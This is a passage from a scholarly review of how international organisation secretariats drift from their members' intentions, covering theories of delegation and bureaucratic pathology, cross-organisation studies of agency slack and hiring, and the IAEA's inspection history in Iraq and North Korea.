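De Gaulle's government effectively paralysed the Community's institutions by boycotting them in the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66. Stanley Hoffmann had already argued that neofunctionalists underestimated nationalism and governments' attachment to sovereignty. He also expected outside pressures to divide the members. Haas himself came to see the theory's neglect of the outside world as a serious shortcoming. By the mid-1970s he had declared the theory "obsolete" and proposed that scholars study international interdependence in general.

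Andrew Moravcsik objected that states drove the bargains. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998) he argued that governments integrated when it served economic interests at home, agreed on terms that reflected their relative bargaining power, and gave common institutions authority so that their promises to one another would be credible. On this account, supranational officials were rarely decisive. The vetoes of 1959 and the vote of 1981 fit his view well, because both times the staff asked for powers and received them only when the large members agreed.

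Neofunctionalists reply that these critics look mainly at treaty negotiations, where governments are bound to appear in charge. Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz studied the periods between negotiations. In their account, traders want common rules and test the limits of existing ones, European judges clarify them, and the rules gradually move away from what governments first intended. The two camps thus disagree partly because they study different events. A search for drift should probably begin with routine decisions, where a secretariat has the most freedom, though later negotiations show whether governments object strongly enough to reverse those decisions.

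The theory revived along with the EEC in the mid-1980s, in more cautious forms. Schmitter's version allows for several outcomes besides spillover. For example, members may give a body more authority without widening its scope, or withdraw from earlier commitments. In 2004 Haas wrote that the tradition was "no longer obsolescent". The revisions fit the European record better, but they also make the theory harder to refute, because it can now accommodate expansion, stagnation and retreat.

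### Bureaucratic authority and its pathologies

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) offered a sociological account of what international staff want. Principal-agent theory leaves the analyst to specify what the agent wants. Barnett and Finnemore thought this was easy enough for a doctor or a lawyer, who would be in business without any particular client, but much harder for an organisation when states created it and wrote its mission statement.

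The economist William Niskanen proposed in 1971 that bureaucrats seek larger budgets, and later scholars added that they protect their turf. Barnett and Finnemore accept that organisations care about budgets and turf, but doubt that these are their only interests, or even their main ones. For instance, many officials of NATO and of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations, though officials who only wanted bigger budgets would have welcomed it.

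Their alternative comes from Max Weber. A bureaucracy has authority because it follows impersonal rules, which people in modern societies consider legitimate, and because its staff know things that others do not. The rules and the expertise make its decisions look technical, even when those decisions serve particular values. Staff can therefore gain power without anyone trying to seize it.

Much of this power lies in classifying things. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has its own working definition of a refugee, which affects where thousands of people may live. Similarly, an inspectorate decides whether a discrepancy is an anomaly or a violation.

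One task can also lead to another. The UN and the EU began to train police in countries outside the West. A professional police force requires courts, courts require lawyers, and lawyers require a code of law, so international staff ended up taking on a package of reforms. This resembles functional spillover, except that the pressure comes from the staff's idea of a proper legal system.

Barnett and Finnemore use "pathology" for behaviour that grows out of a bureaucracy's own culture and undermines its stated mission. They describe five ways in which it can arise:

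- Procedures become ends in themselves. UN officials came to treat elections as the sign of a successful mission and held them even where the evidence suggested that they were premature.
- Staff apply general rules to cases that do not fit. Critics of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) say that it prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis, as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not overspent.
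- Exceptions become normal. Staff bend a rule once after careful thought, then again with less, and their successors may never learn that anyone considered it risky.
- Professionals lose touch with the outside world. James Ferguson found that the World Bank's description of Lesotho bore little resemblance to what historians or geographers saw there, but presented exactly the problems that the Bank knew how to solve.
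- Departments with different cultures pull in different directions. UNHCR's lawyers insisted on refugees' rights, while its regional bureaus were readier to accept risky returns if these satisfied member states or helped a peace agreement.

The third comes closest to drift as defined earlier, because the departure accumulates and nobody has to intend it. The idea comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no research on it in international organisations, but offered UNHCR as a possible case. Before 1980 the agency insisted that refugees' return home be safe and voluntary. Over the following years, according to many commentators, it steadily relaxed these requirements and began to weigh them against other goals, such as building peace. Involuntary returns became more frequent.

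That case also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of bureaucratic culture from those of pressure by states. Governments that no longer wanted to host refugees had an obvious interest in easier returns, and UNHCR's regional bureaus took members' interests into account. The agency may have drifted, or it may have followed its members as their aims changed. Barnett and Finnemore acknowledge that states sometimes drive such behaviour, and they describe the link between bureaucratic culture and failure as probabilistic. Their examples illustrate the mechanisms well but do not establish how common those mechanisms are.

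They expect pathologies to be worst where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and professional norms are strong. A technical inspectorate would have a fairly precise mission, but it would recruit heavily from one or two professions. Its feedback would also be poor in one respect, because nobody may ever discover a violation the inspectors missed.

### The WHO and the WTO

Staff with aims of their own may still lack the means to pursue them. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson combine the sociological account of preferences with the principal-agent account of control and apply both to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

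These theories start with who the staff are. Professionals with a common training tend to share a view of what the organisation is for, and may come to see themselves as trustees of a wider community and not just as the members' employees. Officials on loan from governments are less likely to develop such a view. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* records that the WHO has always had the right to recruit without its members' explicit approval, so its staff clearly belong to the first group. But professional staff do not always want something different from governments, because their organisation depends on its members for money and survival.

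An outside event then gives staff an occasion to act. The WHO did not issue travel warnings until the SARS epidemic of 2003, when its medical staff began issuing them even though a warning can badly damage the economy of the country it names. In a case against the United States, WTO judges gave non-state actors a standing in disputes that they had previously lacked. Cortell and Peterson conclude that staff in both organisations moved policy away from the states' preferences and toward their own.

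Whether staff succeed depends on the institution's design. They are more likely to succeed if they can use their powers without first asking permission and if, as in the delegation models, the voting rules make their actions hard to reverse. Cortell and Peterson distinguish between staff who act alone against the members' collective intentions and staff who persuade the members to approve a change. The two are easy to confuse after a crisis, because governments may then welcome powers they would have refused a year earlier. The widening of nuclear inspection powers after 1991 also raises the question of whether staff acted alone or persuaded the members.

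Two successes do not show how often professional staff try and fail. Even in these cases, neither organisation could have acted without at least the tacit support of some members. Crises also do not always strengthen a secretariat. *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (2021) argues that bodies with more authority and bureaucratic capacity are better able to turn a crisis to their advantage, yet the WHO lost American funding during the pandemic amid accusations of bias toward China.

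*You're Fired!* (Zaccaria, 2022) examines how the Trump administration disabled the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court. Members appoint its judges by consensus, so the United States could block new appointments until too few judges remained to hear a case. A single state could therefore shut down the court, even though members had found it hard to overturn the court's rulings because that also required consensus. Drift at a treaty body may thus end abruptly, and the other members may lose a service they still want.

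### When staff and members want the same thing

Jankauskas (2021) argues in *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* that there may be no significant conflict between staff and states, though the other scholars discussed here all look for one. In what he calls stewardship, the staff try to balance the members' competing preferences and find solutions in the interest of all. In return, members trust the staff and control them lightly, often through informal contacts.

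Jankauskas draws on interviews and documents from two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). The FAO fitted the usual picture of a principal and a self-interested agent, while the WFP came close to stewardship. He also found that even where organisations have similar formal controls, their members use those controls very differently, depending on how far they trust the staff. An oversight clause in a treaty is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight takes place.

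Trust is imperfect evidence, however, because members who trust a secretariat check it less and so are less likely to discover any slack. The WFP's good relations with governments may also have another explanation. It depends on voluntary contributions, and its staff have a strong reason to keep donors content because they can leave at any time.

Stewardship may also be harder in an inspectorate than in food aid, because a member that the inspectors accuse will not feel that the staff have found a solution that serves everyone. Jankauskas claims only that researchers should find out how staff behave before assuming the worst, not that every secretariat behaves like the WFP's.

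For a new technical inspectorate, the theories lead to different expectations about the first twenty years.

| Theory | What the inspectorate would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neofunctionalism | Find that its task requires rules in adjoining fields; win allies among firms and ministries, who press for a wider mandate | Known gaps in its mandate stay open for years, and firms keep lobbying their own capitals |
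| State bargaining (Moravcsik) | Gain powers only when the strongest members want it to have them, and lose them when they do not | The staff obtain and keep a power that the strongest members opposed |
| Budget-seeking | Ask for more money, posts and tasks every year, whatever the need | The staff turn down tasks that come with funding |
| Bureaucratic culture | Hold to familiar methods as the technology changes; let small exceptions become routine | The staff drop established methods when evidence shows that they fail |
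| Professional staff, crisis and design (Cortell and Peterson) | Stay close to its mandate until a crisis, then stretch it if the rules let the staff act first | Staff on loan from governments stretch the mandate as often as career professionals do |
| Stewardship | Do what the members jointly want under light, informal control | Closer scrutiny uncovers slack that trusting members had missed |

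## Comparisons across many international organisations

Cortell and Peterson's two cases could not show how often professional staff move a body away from its members' wishes (agency slack), or which kinds of body are prone to it. That requires comparing many organisations, using a measure of slack that works for all of them. Staff do not report slack and outsiders rarely see it, so Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, inferred it from what member states did to their secretariats.

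### Sixteen UN bodies and their members' reactions

Members who think that a secretariat has departed from their wishes can watch it more closely or punish it. Heldt and colleagues looked for two signs of closer watching (hiring someone to evaluate the secretariat and setting up a committee to monitor it) and two of punishment (cutting its budget and cutting its staff). A body that has faced three or more of these reactions scores 1 for slack, while two reactions score 0.7, one scores 0.3, and none scores 0. A reaction discussed at length in the source documents could count double.

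Most of the information came from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which independently oversees 28 UN entities. The Unit had published 23 reports in a standard format, covering sixteen organisations. These make seventeen cases because the World Tourism Organization (UNWTO) is counted twice, before and after a reorganisation.

The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, scored 1. The inspectors described an "organizational malaise" in which members had lost interest and the secretariat had gained leverage. Contributions outside its regular budget fell from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010, which the researchers counted as a budget cut. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) scored 0. Its members helped manage it day to day and took part in appointing professional staff, and the researchers found no sign of any of the four reactions.

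Heldt and colleagues then asked which features of an organisation go together with slack. They expected four to matter:

- Staffing rules favour the secretariat. It recruits by competition and controls promotions, whereas elsewhere members vet recruits or pay for particular posts.
- Outsiders such as companies, charities and other organisations have wide access to the body's work.
- Authority is dispersed within the secretariat, so its head can blame a department when something goes wrong.
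- The mandate is vague, so staff have more room to interpret it.

They also scored each feature from 0 to 1. They based the scores for the mandate on founding treaties and those for the other three features on the inspectors' reports.

### Looking for combinations

Seventeen cases are too few for most statistical methods, so the researchers used qualitative comparative analysis. This method identifies combinations of features that nearly always accompany the outcome, and there can be several such combinations. A regression, by contrast, estimates how much each feature adds on average. A case's score for a combination is its lowest score on any of the features in it. For example, a body that scores 0.7 on staffing and 1 on outside access scores 0.7 on the combination of the two.

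Two combinations of conditions were associated with slack, and both included staffing rules that favoured the secretariat. The first also included wide access for outsiders, as at the World Health Organization. The second also included dispersed authority and a vague mandate, as at UNCTAD. Together, the two combinations accounted for nine of the eleven cases of slack.

The analysis summarises the fit in two numbers, consistency and coverage, which readers can check against the published scores. Across the seventeen cases, the scores for belonging to either combination total 8.1, of which 7.8 overlaps with the scores for slack. Dividing 7.8 by 8.1 gives a consistency of 0.96, so bodies with these features almost always showed slack. The slack scores total 10.7, and dividing 7.8 by 10.7 gives a coverage of 0.73, the share of slack that the combinations account for.

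Staffing rules appear in both combinations. They were nearly a necessary condition, with a consistency of 0.85 against the conventional threshold of 0.90. A simple count of the cases shows the same pattern.

| | Slack (0.7 or 1) | Little or no slack (0 or 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing rules favour the secretariat | 10: ILO (labour), IMO (shipping), ITU (telecommunications), UNCTAD, UNESCO (education, science and culture), UNIDO (industrial development), UPU (post), WHO, WIPO (intellectual property), UNWTO before its reorganisation | 1: FAO |
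| Staffing rules favour the members | 1: UNODC (drugs and crime) | 5: IAEA, ICAO, UNOPS (project services), WFP, UNWTO after its reorganisation |

The count also suggests that the other three features explain little. Of the eleven cases in which staffing rules favoured the secretariat, only the FAO and the IMO fell outside both combinations. Excluding the FAO improves the fit because it showed little slack, but excluding the IMO worsens the fit because it did show slack. Very few cases therefore provide evidence that wide access, dispersed authority or a vague mandate matters in addition to staffing.

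Heldt and colleagues looked more closely at the two exceptions. The FAO's managers controlled recruitment, but they relied heavily on temporary workers. In the year to June 2001 the organisation issued 6,477 short-term contracts, almost twice the number of regular staff. Temporary workers have little time to absorb a secretariat's outlook, which may explain why control over hiring did not lead to slack.

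The UN drugs and crime office, UNODC, is harder to explain. Members had considerable control over its staffing because they earmarked most of their money, yet it received the top score for slack. Heldt and colleagues point out that only a few donors had this control and that the other three features were all present. But UNOPS and the reorganised UNWTO also had these three features, and neither showed much slack. UNODC was also the product of a 1997 merger that was still incomplete, with two governing commissions and two budgets, and this may matter more than any of the four features.

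UNWTO is the only organisation compared at two points in time. After the reorganisation, its staffing rules moved from favouring the secretariat to favouring the members, and its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3. Authority within the secretariat became more dispersed over the same period, which should have increased slack if that feature mattered much. The case supports the finding on staffing, though it is only one organisation and other things may have changed too.

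### Slack that members do not punish

The measure detects slack only once members have reacted, a serious flaw that Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. A secretariat that drifts unnoticed for ten years scores 0, as does one whose members notice the drift and tolerate it.

The World Food Programme, Jankauskas's example of stewardship, scored 0. That could mean there was nothing to punish, or that its members trusted it and did not look for anything. The two studies seem to disagree about the FAO, which fitted Jankauskas's description of a self-interested agent but scored only 0.3 here. Timing may explain the difference, because much of the evidence behind the FAO's score comes from a 2002 report.

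Members can also react when there has been no slack. UNCTAD's contributions fell during a global financial crisis, when many governments were cutting spending. Heldt and colleagues describe how UNESCO lost its American funding after its executive board admitted Palestine in 2011. The United States regarded the admission as slippage by the secretariat. But member states sit on that board, so under the definitions used here the members made this decision over a minority's objections, even if the staff encouraged it.

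The finding on staffing has another possible explanation. Members who control appointments can deal with a wayward official quietly, by replacing that person or declining to renew a contract. Without that control, they have to use cruder means, such as cutting the budget or setting up a committee, and these are what the study counts. Secretariats might therefore slack equally often whoever controls appointments, but the slacking would show up in the study's measure mainly where staffing rules favour the secretariat.

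These problems affect what can be concluded about the IAEA from the study. The agency's score of 0.3, which came from a single budget cut, puts it outside the slack group. The inspectors had described a Director General and senior managers who kept tight control through weekly meetings. Staffing rules favoured the members, outsiders had limited access and the mandate was precise. No other case combined all four features, so the IAEA's low score cannot show that they prevent slack. One more reaction by its members, such as hiring an evaluator, would have raised the score to 0.7 and put the agency in the slack group.

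### What secretariats hire people to do

Researchers can use job advertisements to track a secretariat's work even when no member state has objected to it. For a working paper of February 2026, Liu collected 630,500 advertisements posted by 234 organisations from 2007 to 2024. Departments write the advertisements to attract suitable candidates, so they have little reason to tailor the wording to please governments. Member states usually approve the budget and the number of posts but rarely look closely at what each job involves.

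Liu labelled 3,106 advertisements by hand, then used them to train a language model to sort the rest into 27 categories, such as health, trade and artificial intelligence. If a job covers three issues, each issue counts as a third of the job. The average across an organisation's new jobs shows how it divides its effort. International staff often have short contracts, so new jobs should resemble the work of the whole secretariat fairly closely.

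This work can change a good deal while the formal mandate stays the same. The Measuring International Authority dataset, which codes what treaties and other formal decisions allow organisations to do, shows almost no change at UNESCO or the WHO for decades. The advertisements, however, show UNESCO moving away from education. Growth in one field also tends to reduce hiring in another. UN organisations add only about 3% to their staff each year, and an IMF official told Liu that the Fund's new climate economists were taking places that would have gone to traditional macroeconomists.

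Liu's explanation is that officials want secure careers and work that matters, and that both depend on attention and money from the lead state, the member whose support the organisation needs most. Senior managers therefore try to anticipate what that state will care about and hire accordingly. At the Caribbean Development Bank, according to a former senior official, staff and many members wanted to lend more to private businesses, but the idea made little progress because Canada was not interested. Work on gender, which Canada favoured, expanded.

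Staff can also go further than the lead state wants. In 2023 a senior US Treasury official said the IMF should not be an expert on climate issues, although the Biden administration supported international climate cooperation. Liu treats such complaints as marking the limit of what the lead state will tolerate.

### The tests on AI and climate

Liu tested the explanation with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group of organisations after an event with the change in a control group that the event should hardly affect. For example, if digital work rose from 10% to 30% of new jobs in the first group and from 10% to 12% in the control group, the estimated effect would be 18 percentage points. This is the first group's 20-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise, which estimates what would have happened without the event.

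The event for AI was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu defined each organisation's lead state as the member with the largest economy, and measured that state's priorities by whether its speeches at the UN General Assembly mentioned AI more often after the release. Where they did, the share of new work on telecommunications and AI rose by 23.7 points relative to the control group. Liu found no significant rise in the other organisations that the event might have affected.

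Climate work followed a similar pattern. During the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, it increased substantially at organisations whose lead state was paying more attention to the subject. Liu estimates about 121 extra climate posts per organisation. In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the climate share fell by about 26 points at eleven development organisations in which the United States had the largest economy. Across all organisations with the United States as lead state, the fall was 8.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

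For climate work, Liu tested whether states brought about these changes by paying for them. Across 90 organisations, more earmarked climate money, which donors give for that stated purpose, did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later. This fits the view that secretariats move first, but governments could still have applied pressure in other ways, such as in private meetings or through the regular budget.

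### How well the results hold up

Using GDP to identify the lead state sometimes gives odd results. Liu describes Japan as having great influence over the Asian Development Bank and partly attributes the bank's climate work to Japanese interests. Yet in the test of the 2016 election, the bank counts as led by the United States because the American economy is larger. The African Development Bank is in the same group. The Asian Development Bank also became more focused on climate from 2015 to 2024, which is easier to explain if Japan is its lead state.

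The AI result depends on a judgement about three countries. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu counted them as not prioritising it because the United States preferred decentralised regulation to multilateral governance, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia mainly wanted help for developing countries. These reasons are defensible, but the classification determines which organisations go into which group, and the United States alone is the largest economy in most of the UN system and in many development banks.

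As a result, nearly all of the 48 organisations whose lead state prioritised AI are European. Many are EU agencies, including those for cybersecurity and for large IT systems. The EU was writing its AI Act and other digital laws at the time, so its agencies had reasons to hire digital specialists whatever their lead state's priorities. Liu removed the European Commission from the analysis and found the same result, but kept the EU agencies in.

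Liu combined AI with telecommunications because the advertisements contained few AI jobs, so the 23.7-point rise does not show how much of the new work concerned AI. The model missed about a quarter of the AI jobs in a test against hand-labelled advertisements, but AI never reached 0.2% of the work described across all the organisations. Most of the measured growth was therefore probably in broader digital work.

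The estimates also rely on small hand-labelled samples, which Liu uses to correct the language model's systematic errors. The main AI results rest on 222 labelled observations for one group and 261 for the other. The climate result around the Paris Agreement rests on only 59 and 36, and its control group has four organisations. For organisations whose lead state had not given climate more priority, the estimate is too uncertain to establish that there was no change. Its chart has a scale from −200 to +200 percentage points, although a share of work cannot change by more than 100.

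Liu reran the AI analysis without a control group, looking for a break in each group's own trend. The estimated immediate rise was 21.4 points (standard error 11.9) in one version and 10.7 points (standard error 8.9) in another that left out the quarter of ChatGPT's release. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The study best supports its descriptive claim that secretariats redirect their hiring while their formal mandates stay the same. They plausibly follow the lead state when they do so, and the interviews and the climate results support this explanation. The AI result adds little support, because the lead state's priorities are hard to separate from the effects of being a European agency.

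### Officials who help to design new organisations

Officials from existing international organisations can influence a new one before it exists. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, studied a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations. States created about 65 of them without such officials. In about 80 cases, officials provided support, such as secretariat services for the negotiations, and in about 35 they contributed to the design.

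The usual test for drift compares a body's work with the treaty its founders agreed. If officials wrote part of that treaty, it already includes their aims, and staff who follow it faithfully will seem not to have drifted. States authorised this influence by signing the treaty, but the founders' control was incomplete from the beginning.

Johnson and Urpelainen also explain why states give design work to officials who disagree with them. On a line where the present arrangement is at 0 and the new body that states want is at 1, officials at −0.5 want a change in the opposite direction, so no change would suit both sides. Officials at 1.4 want to go further than the states, so they are keen to take part, and states can restrict them without losing their help.

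Officials at 0.3 want some change, but less than the states do. If they stand to lose a lot by designing the new body, for example because it would take over their own programmes, they may do the work badly or not at all. States that need their expertise then have to offer them more freedom to shape the result. A larger disagreement can therefore lead states to allow more discretion, rather than less as in the standard model of delegation.

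Their main example is UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV/AIDS. By 1993 the Netherlands, Sweden, the United States and other donors wanted a single body to take over the separate AIDS programmes of the WHO and five other organisations. Officials in all six opposed the idea. Donors threatened to cut off funding, but they needed the officials' knowledge and contacts, so they eventually let the officials design the new body. The officials gave each of the six organisations a permanent place on its board, while member states rotate through 22 seats. They also reserved five places for civil society, which no UN body had done before.

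In two other cases, officials had less to lose or wanted more change than the states did. Staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) helped design the International Energy Agency after the oil embargo of 1973. They largely agreed with the states on what to do, but still secured their own secretary-general's right to nominate the new agency's head. The UN Environment Programme had ambitious plans for a body to reduce pollution in the Caribbean. The United States, which paid about a third of the Programme's budget, cut its contribution and examined the proposals closely. The convention that states signed in 1983 lacked the specific targets the staff had wanted.

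The wider sample is less direct evidence for the argument. Officials had more say in designing organisations that needed more specialised knowledge, while those that states created alone tended to be political forums. But the sample cannot show whether officials disagreed with states, which is central to the theory, so Johnson and Urpelainen relied on the three case studies for that. They also took much of their information from short yearbook entries. When the depth of officials' involvement was unclear, they coded it as only a supporting role, so the figure of 35 may be too low. The sample includes only organisations that still existed in 2008, which leaves out designs that failed early.

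An AI body would need a lot of specialised knowledge, so officials from existing organisations would probably help design it. Some might want to protect their own AI programmes. On this theory, they could get permanent seats or a say in appointments in return for their help.

### Whether the studies measure the same thing

Other researchers have measured how much authority states hand over. Brown proposed a numerical measure in *Measuring Delegation* (2010), and Heldt and colleagues present their findings as an addition to that work. The amount of authority does not measure drift, however, because staff may use wide powers exactly as member states want.

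| Study | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | How much authority states delegate | How staff use that authority |
| Johnson and Urpelainen | How far officials took part in designing a new body | What the new body did afterwards |
| Heldt and colleagues | How members reacted to a secretariat | Slack that members missed, tolerated or corrected quietly |
| Liu | What new staff are to work on, and whether this follows the lead state | Whether the other members wanted the change, and how well or honestly staff did the work |

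The measures can even give opposite results. Suppose a secretariat shifts its hiring towards what its lead state wants, although most members would prefer it to stick to its original tasks. Liu's method would detect the shift, but the secretariat could still score 0 for slack, because the lead state would have no reason to cut the budget and the other members might be unable to do so without its support. If the secretariat instead defied its lead state and did what the other members wanted, it might lose money and receive a higher slack score.

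The studies do agree that personnel are central. Heldt and colleagues found that both combinations that led to slack included staffing rules, and Liu found that senior managers change an organisation's work through the people they hire. Johnson and Urpelainen trace officials' influence to expertise that states cannot easily replace. But the findings support different remedies. The UN comparison suggests that members should have more control over staffing, whereas Liu's results and Kleine's evidence from the European Commission suggest that the strongest members would benefit most from it. More control would therefore reduce drift but risk letting those members capture the organisation.

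The IAEA's members had reacted too little for it to be placed in the slack group, but Liu estimates that about 40% of its new staff's work fell outside energy, in fields such as health, the environment and agriculture. That does not show drift, because an agency that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology can apply it to crops and medicine with its members' approval. Neither measure shows whether the agency's inspectors reached sound conclusions or went beyond their powers, which is what states would most need to know about an inspectorate.

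## The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA has inspected nuclear material for more than sixty years, and its members have accused it of most of what people fear from an international secretariat. Russia has said the staff were widening their own powers. The United States and Iran have each accused its heads of bias, in opposite directions. To judge these complaints, we have to ask who began the change in each episode, who authorised it, who objected and whose aims it served.

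### The design of 1957

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and eighty-one countries approved its Statute three years later (Hibbs 2017, *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*). When it began work in 1957, its two tasks were to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not serve any military purpose. The founders also expected it to supply members with nuclear services, but that business never developed. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown 2012) describes supplying these services as an original mission that the agency failed to accomplish. The founders' intentions are therefore a poor baseline for measuring drift.

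Critics have long said that a body that promotes nuclear technology cannot also police it. Hibbs accepts that the two roles need to be separated, but doubts that promotion has made the agency reckless. In 2006 he attended a four-day seminar the agency held for countries interested in nuclear power. The head of an East African delegation arrived planning a first plant within ten years and left thinking it would take thirty.

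Combining the tasks also helped to pay for inspections. Most members belong to the agency for its technical assistance, while states with advanced nuclear industries care more about inspection. The two groups therefore agreed that the budgets for assistance and inspection would grow together. Between 1970 and 1994, annual spending on inspections rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the assistance fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. By 2017 the figures were €135 million and €90 million. The link makes it expensive to expand inspections, because the richer members have to pay for more assistance too.

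The Statute places the Director General under the authority and control of the Board of Governors, which now has 35 members. Most Board decisions need a simple majority and budget decisions need two-thirds. Governors usually prefer consensus, a habit that diplomats call the spirit of Vienna, but they can vote when consensus fails. According to the delegation models, the ability to vote should leave the staff less freedom than a unanimity rule would.

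The agency's Statute also requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum, and professional staff normally serve no more than seven years, with exceptions for some posts. This rotation makes it harder for the staff to develop a common outlook, but the agency also loses experience. No similar limit applies to the Director General, who has the most influence over what the agency publishes and can be reappointed indefinitely to four-year terms. Sigvard Eklund held the post for 20 years, Hans Blix for 16 and Mohamed ElBaradei for 12.

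The inspectors' powers come mostly from agreements with individual states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks, on all their nuclear material. Member states negotiated a model for these safeguards agreements. According to Brown's slides for his 2012 seminar, *Controlling “the Absolute Weapon”*, the secretariat negotiates each state's agreement and the Board approves it, but not the subsidiary arrangements, which set out how the procedures apply in practice.

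Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by auditing records, weighing and sampling material, and fitting seals and cameras. They aim to detect in time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in each facility.

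If a state breaks its agreement, the agency can punish it only by withdrawing assistance and membership privileges. The Board can also report the state to the UN Security Council.

### Why inspectors have less freedom than their colleagues

Hibbs attributes the difference between the agency's programmes to their legal basis. Safeguards agreements spell out what inspectors may do, so inspectors cannot go much further. But the agreements also oblige the state to allow this work, so inspectors do not need new political approval for each visit. In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, inspectors have fairly little discretion, but states find it hard to interfere with them within those limits.

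No treaty obliges states to comply with the agency's nuclear safety standards. The founders expected the agency to inspect plants for compliance, but it gave up that aim in the 1970s for that reason. The secretariat had been trying since the 1960s to make the standards legally binding, but the Board never agreed. Staff made more progress after accidents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 left the Soviet Union with little political leverage, and three new conventions followed. Yet the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety gave the agency no power to make rules or verify compliance. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the secretariat proposed that states commit themselves to hosting safety reviews, but powerful members defeated the proposal.

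Nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, does not appear in the Statute. The agency nevertheless took up the physical protection of material under safeguards, and later added training, databases and advisory missions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 increased support for this work, but many developing countries resisted its expansion.

This is some of the best evidence that the secretariat has wanted more authority than its members were willing to give, which is only an assumption in the delegation models. It also shows how often the members refused. The staff still gained influence over safety without legal powers, because governments that sell reactors now urge their customers to host the agency's reviews, and a government that declines may appear to its own public to be hiding something. That influence depends on reputation, so states can ignore it if they accept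 the political damage.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Before 1991 they reported no diversion of the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War the Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

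The inspectors had done roughly what the agency's members expected. The model agreement gave the agency a right to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors checked only what the state declared. They could have requested a special inspection elsewhere but had not. This was partly because some states had wanted light inspections when they negotiated the model, and probably partly habit. The failure came from too little independent effort, whereas people usually fear that a secretariat will act too independently.

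The Board first responded in February 1992, when it affirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material and asked states to submit designs for new facilities earlier. In 1993 the secretariat began Programme 93+2, which was meant to work out a stronger system within two years. The staff divided the resulting measures into two groups. They believed existing agreements already permitted the first group, which included swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors could already enter. The Board took note of these measures in 1995, and the secretariat began to apply them.

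The remaining measures needed new legal authority. A committee of member states negotiated them, and the Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

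Members also wrote limits into the protocol. Inspectors may not check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and they need the Board's approval before sampling across wide areas. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, while others, such as Egypt, have long declined to do so.

The Additional Protocol is an authorised change of mandate. The staff proposed much of it, but members negotiated the text, the Board approved it and each state decided whether to accept it. Governments with large civil nuclear industries worried about cost and commercial secrets, and secured some of the limits in the text. The 1995 measures are less clear-cut, because the secretariat judged which ones needed no new authority. Member states accepted that judgement at the time but challenged a similar one in 2012.

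### The special inspection in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. Analysis of that waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

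In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites. The staff showed the photographs to the Board in a closed meeting, and the Board backed the request. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against.

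The secretariat began this confrontation, but it used a power in the existing agreement and had the Board's support before the crisis escalated. North Korea accused the agency of acting for the United States. The United States did supply the photographs, and a secretariat that depends on one member for evidence might see only what that member chooses to show. But the agency first became suspicious because of its own samples, which weakens the claim that the United States had captured it.

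The United States' own deal with North Korea, the Agreed Framework of October 1994, weakens it further. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, but the deal put off for years the inspections needed to establish how much plutonium it had already produced. The lead state thus accepted less verification than the secretariat had asked for, and the secretariat could do little about it.

The agency has not since pressed for a special inspection against a state's will, although the Board confirmed this power in 1992. Unlike the biased staff in the model with a cap, the secretariat has stayed well within the limit of its authority here, probably because a refused inspection makes the agency look weak and can drive a state out of the treaty.

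### The dispute over the state-level concept

The secretariat traditionally planned inspections by facility. The type and amount of material at a plant determined how often inspectors came and what they checked. For example, inspectors were to verify spent reactor fuel about every three months, because a state would need about that long to turn it into weapon material. Two countries with the same kind of reactor could expect similar inspections, even if only one of them had a plant that could extract plutonium.

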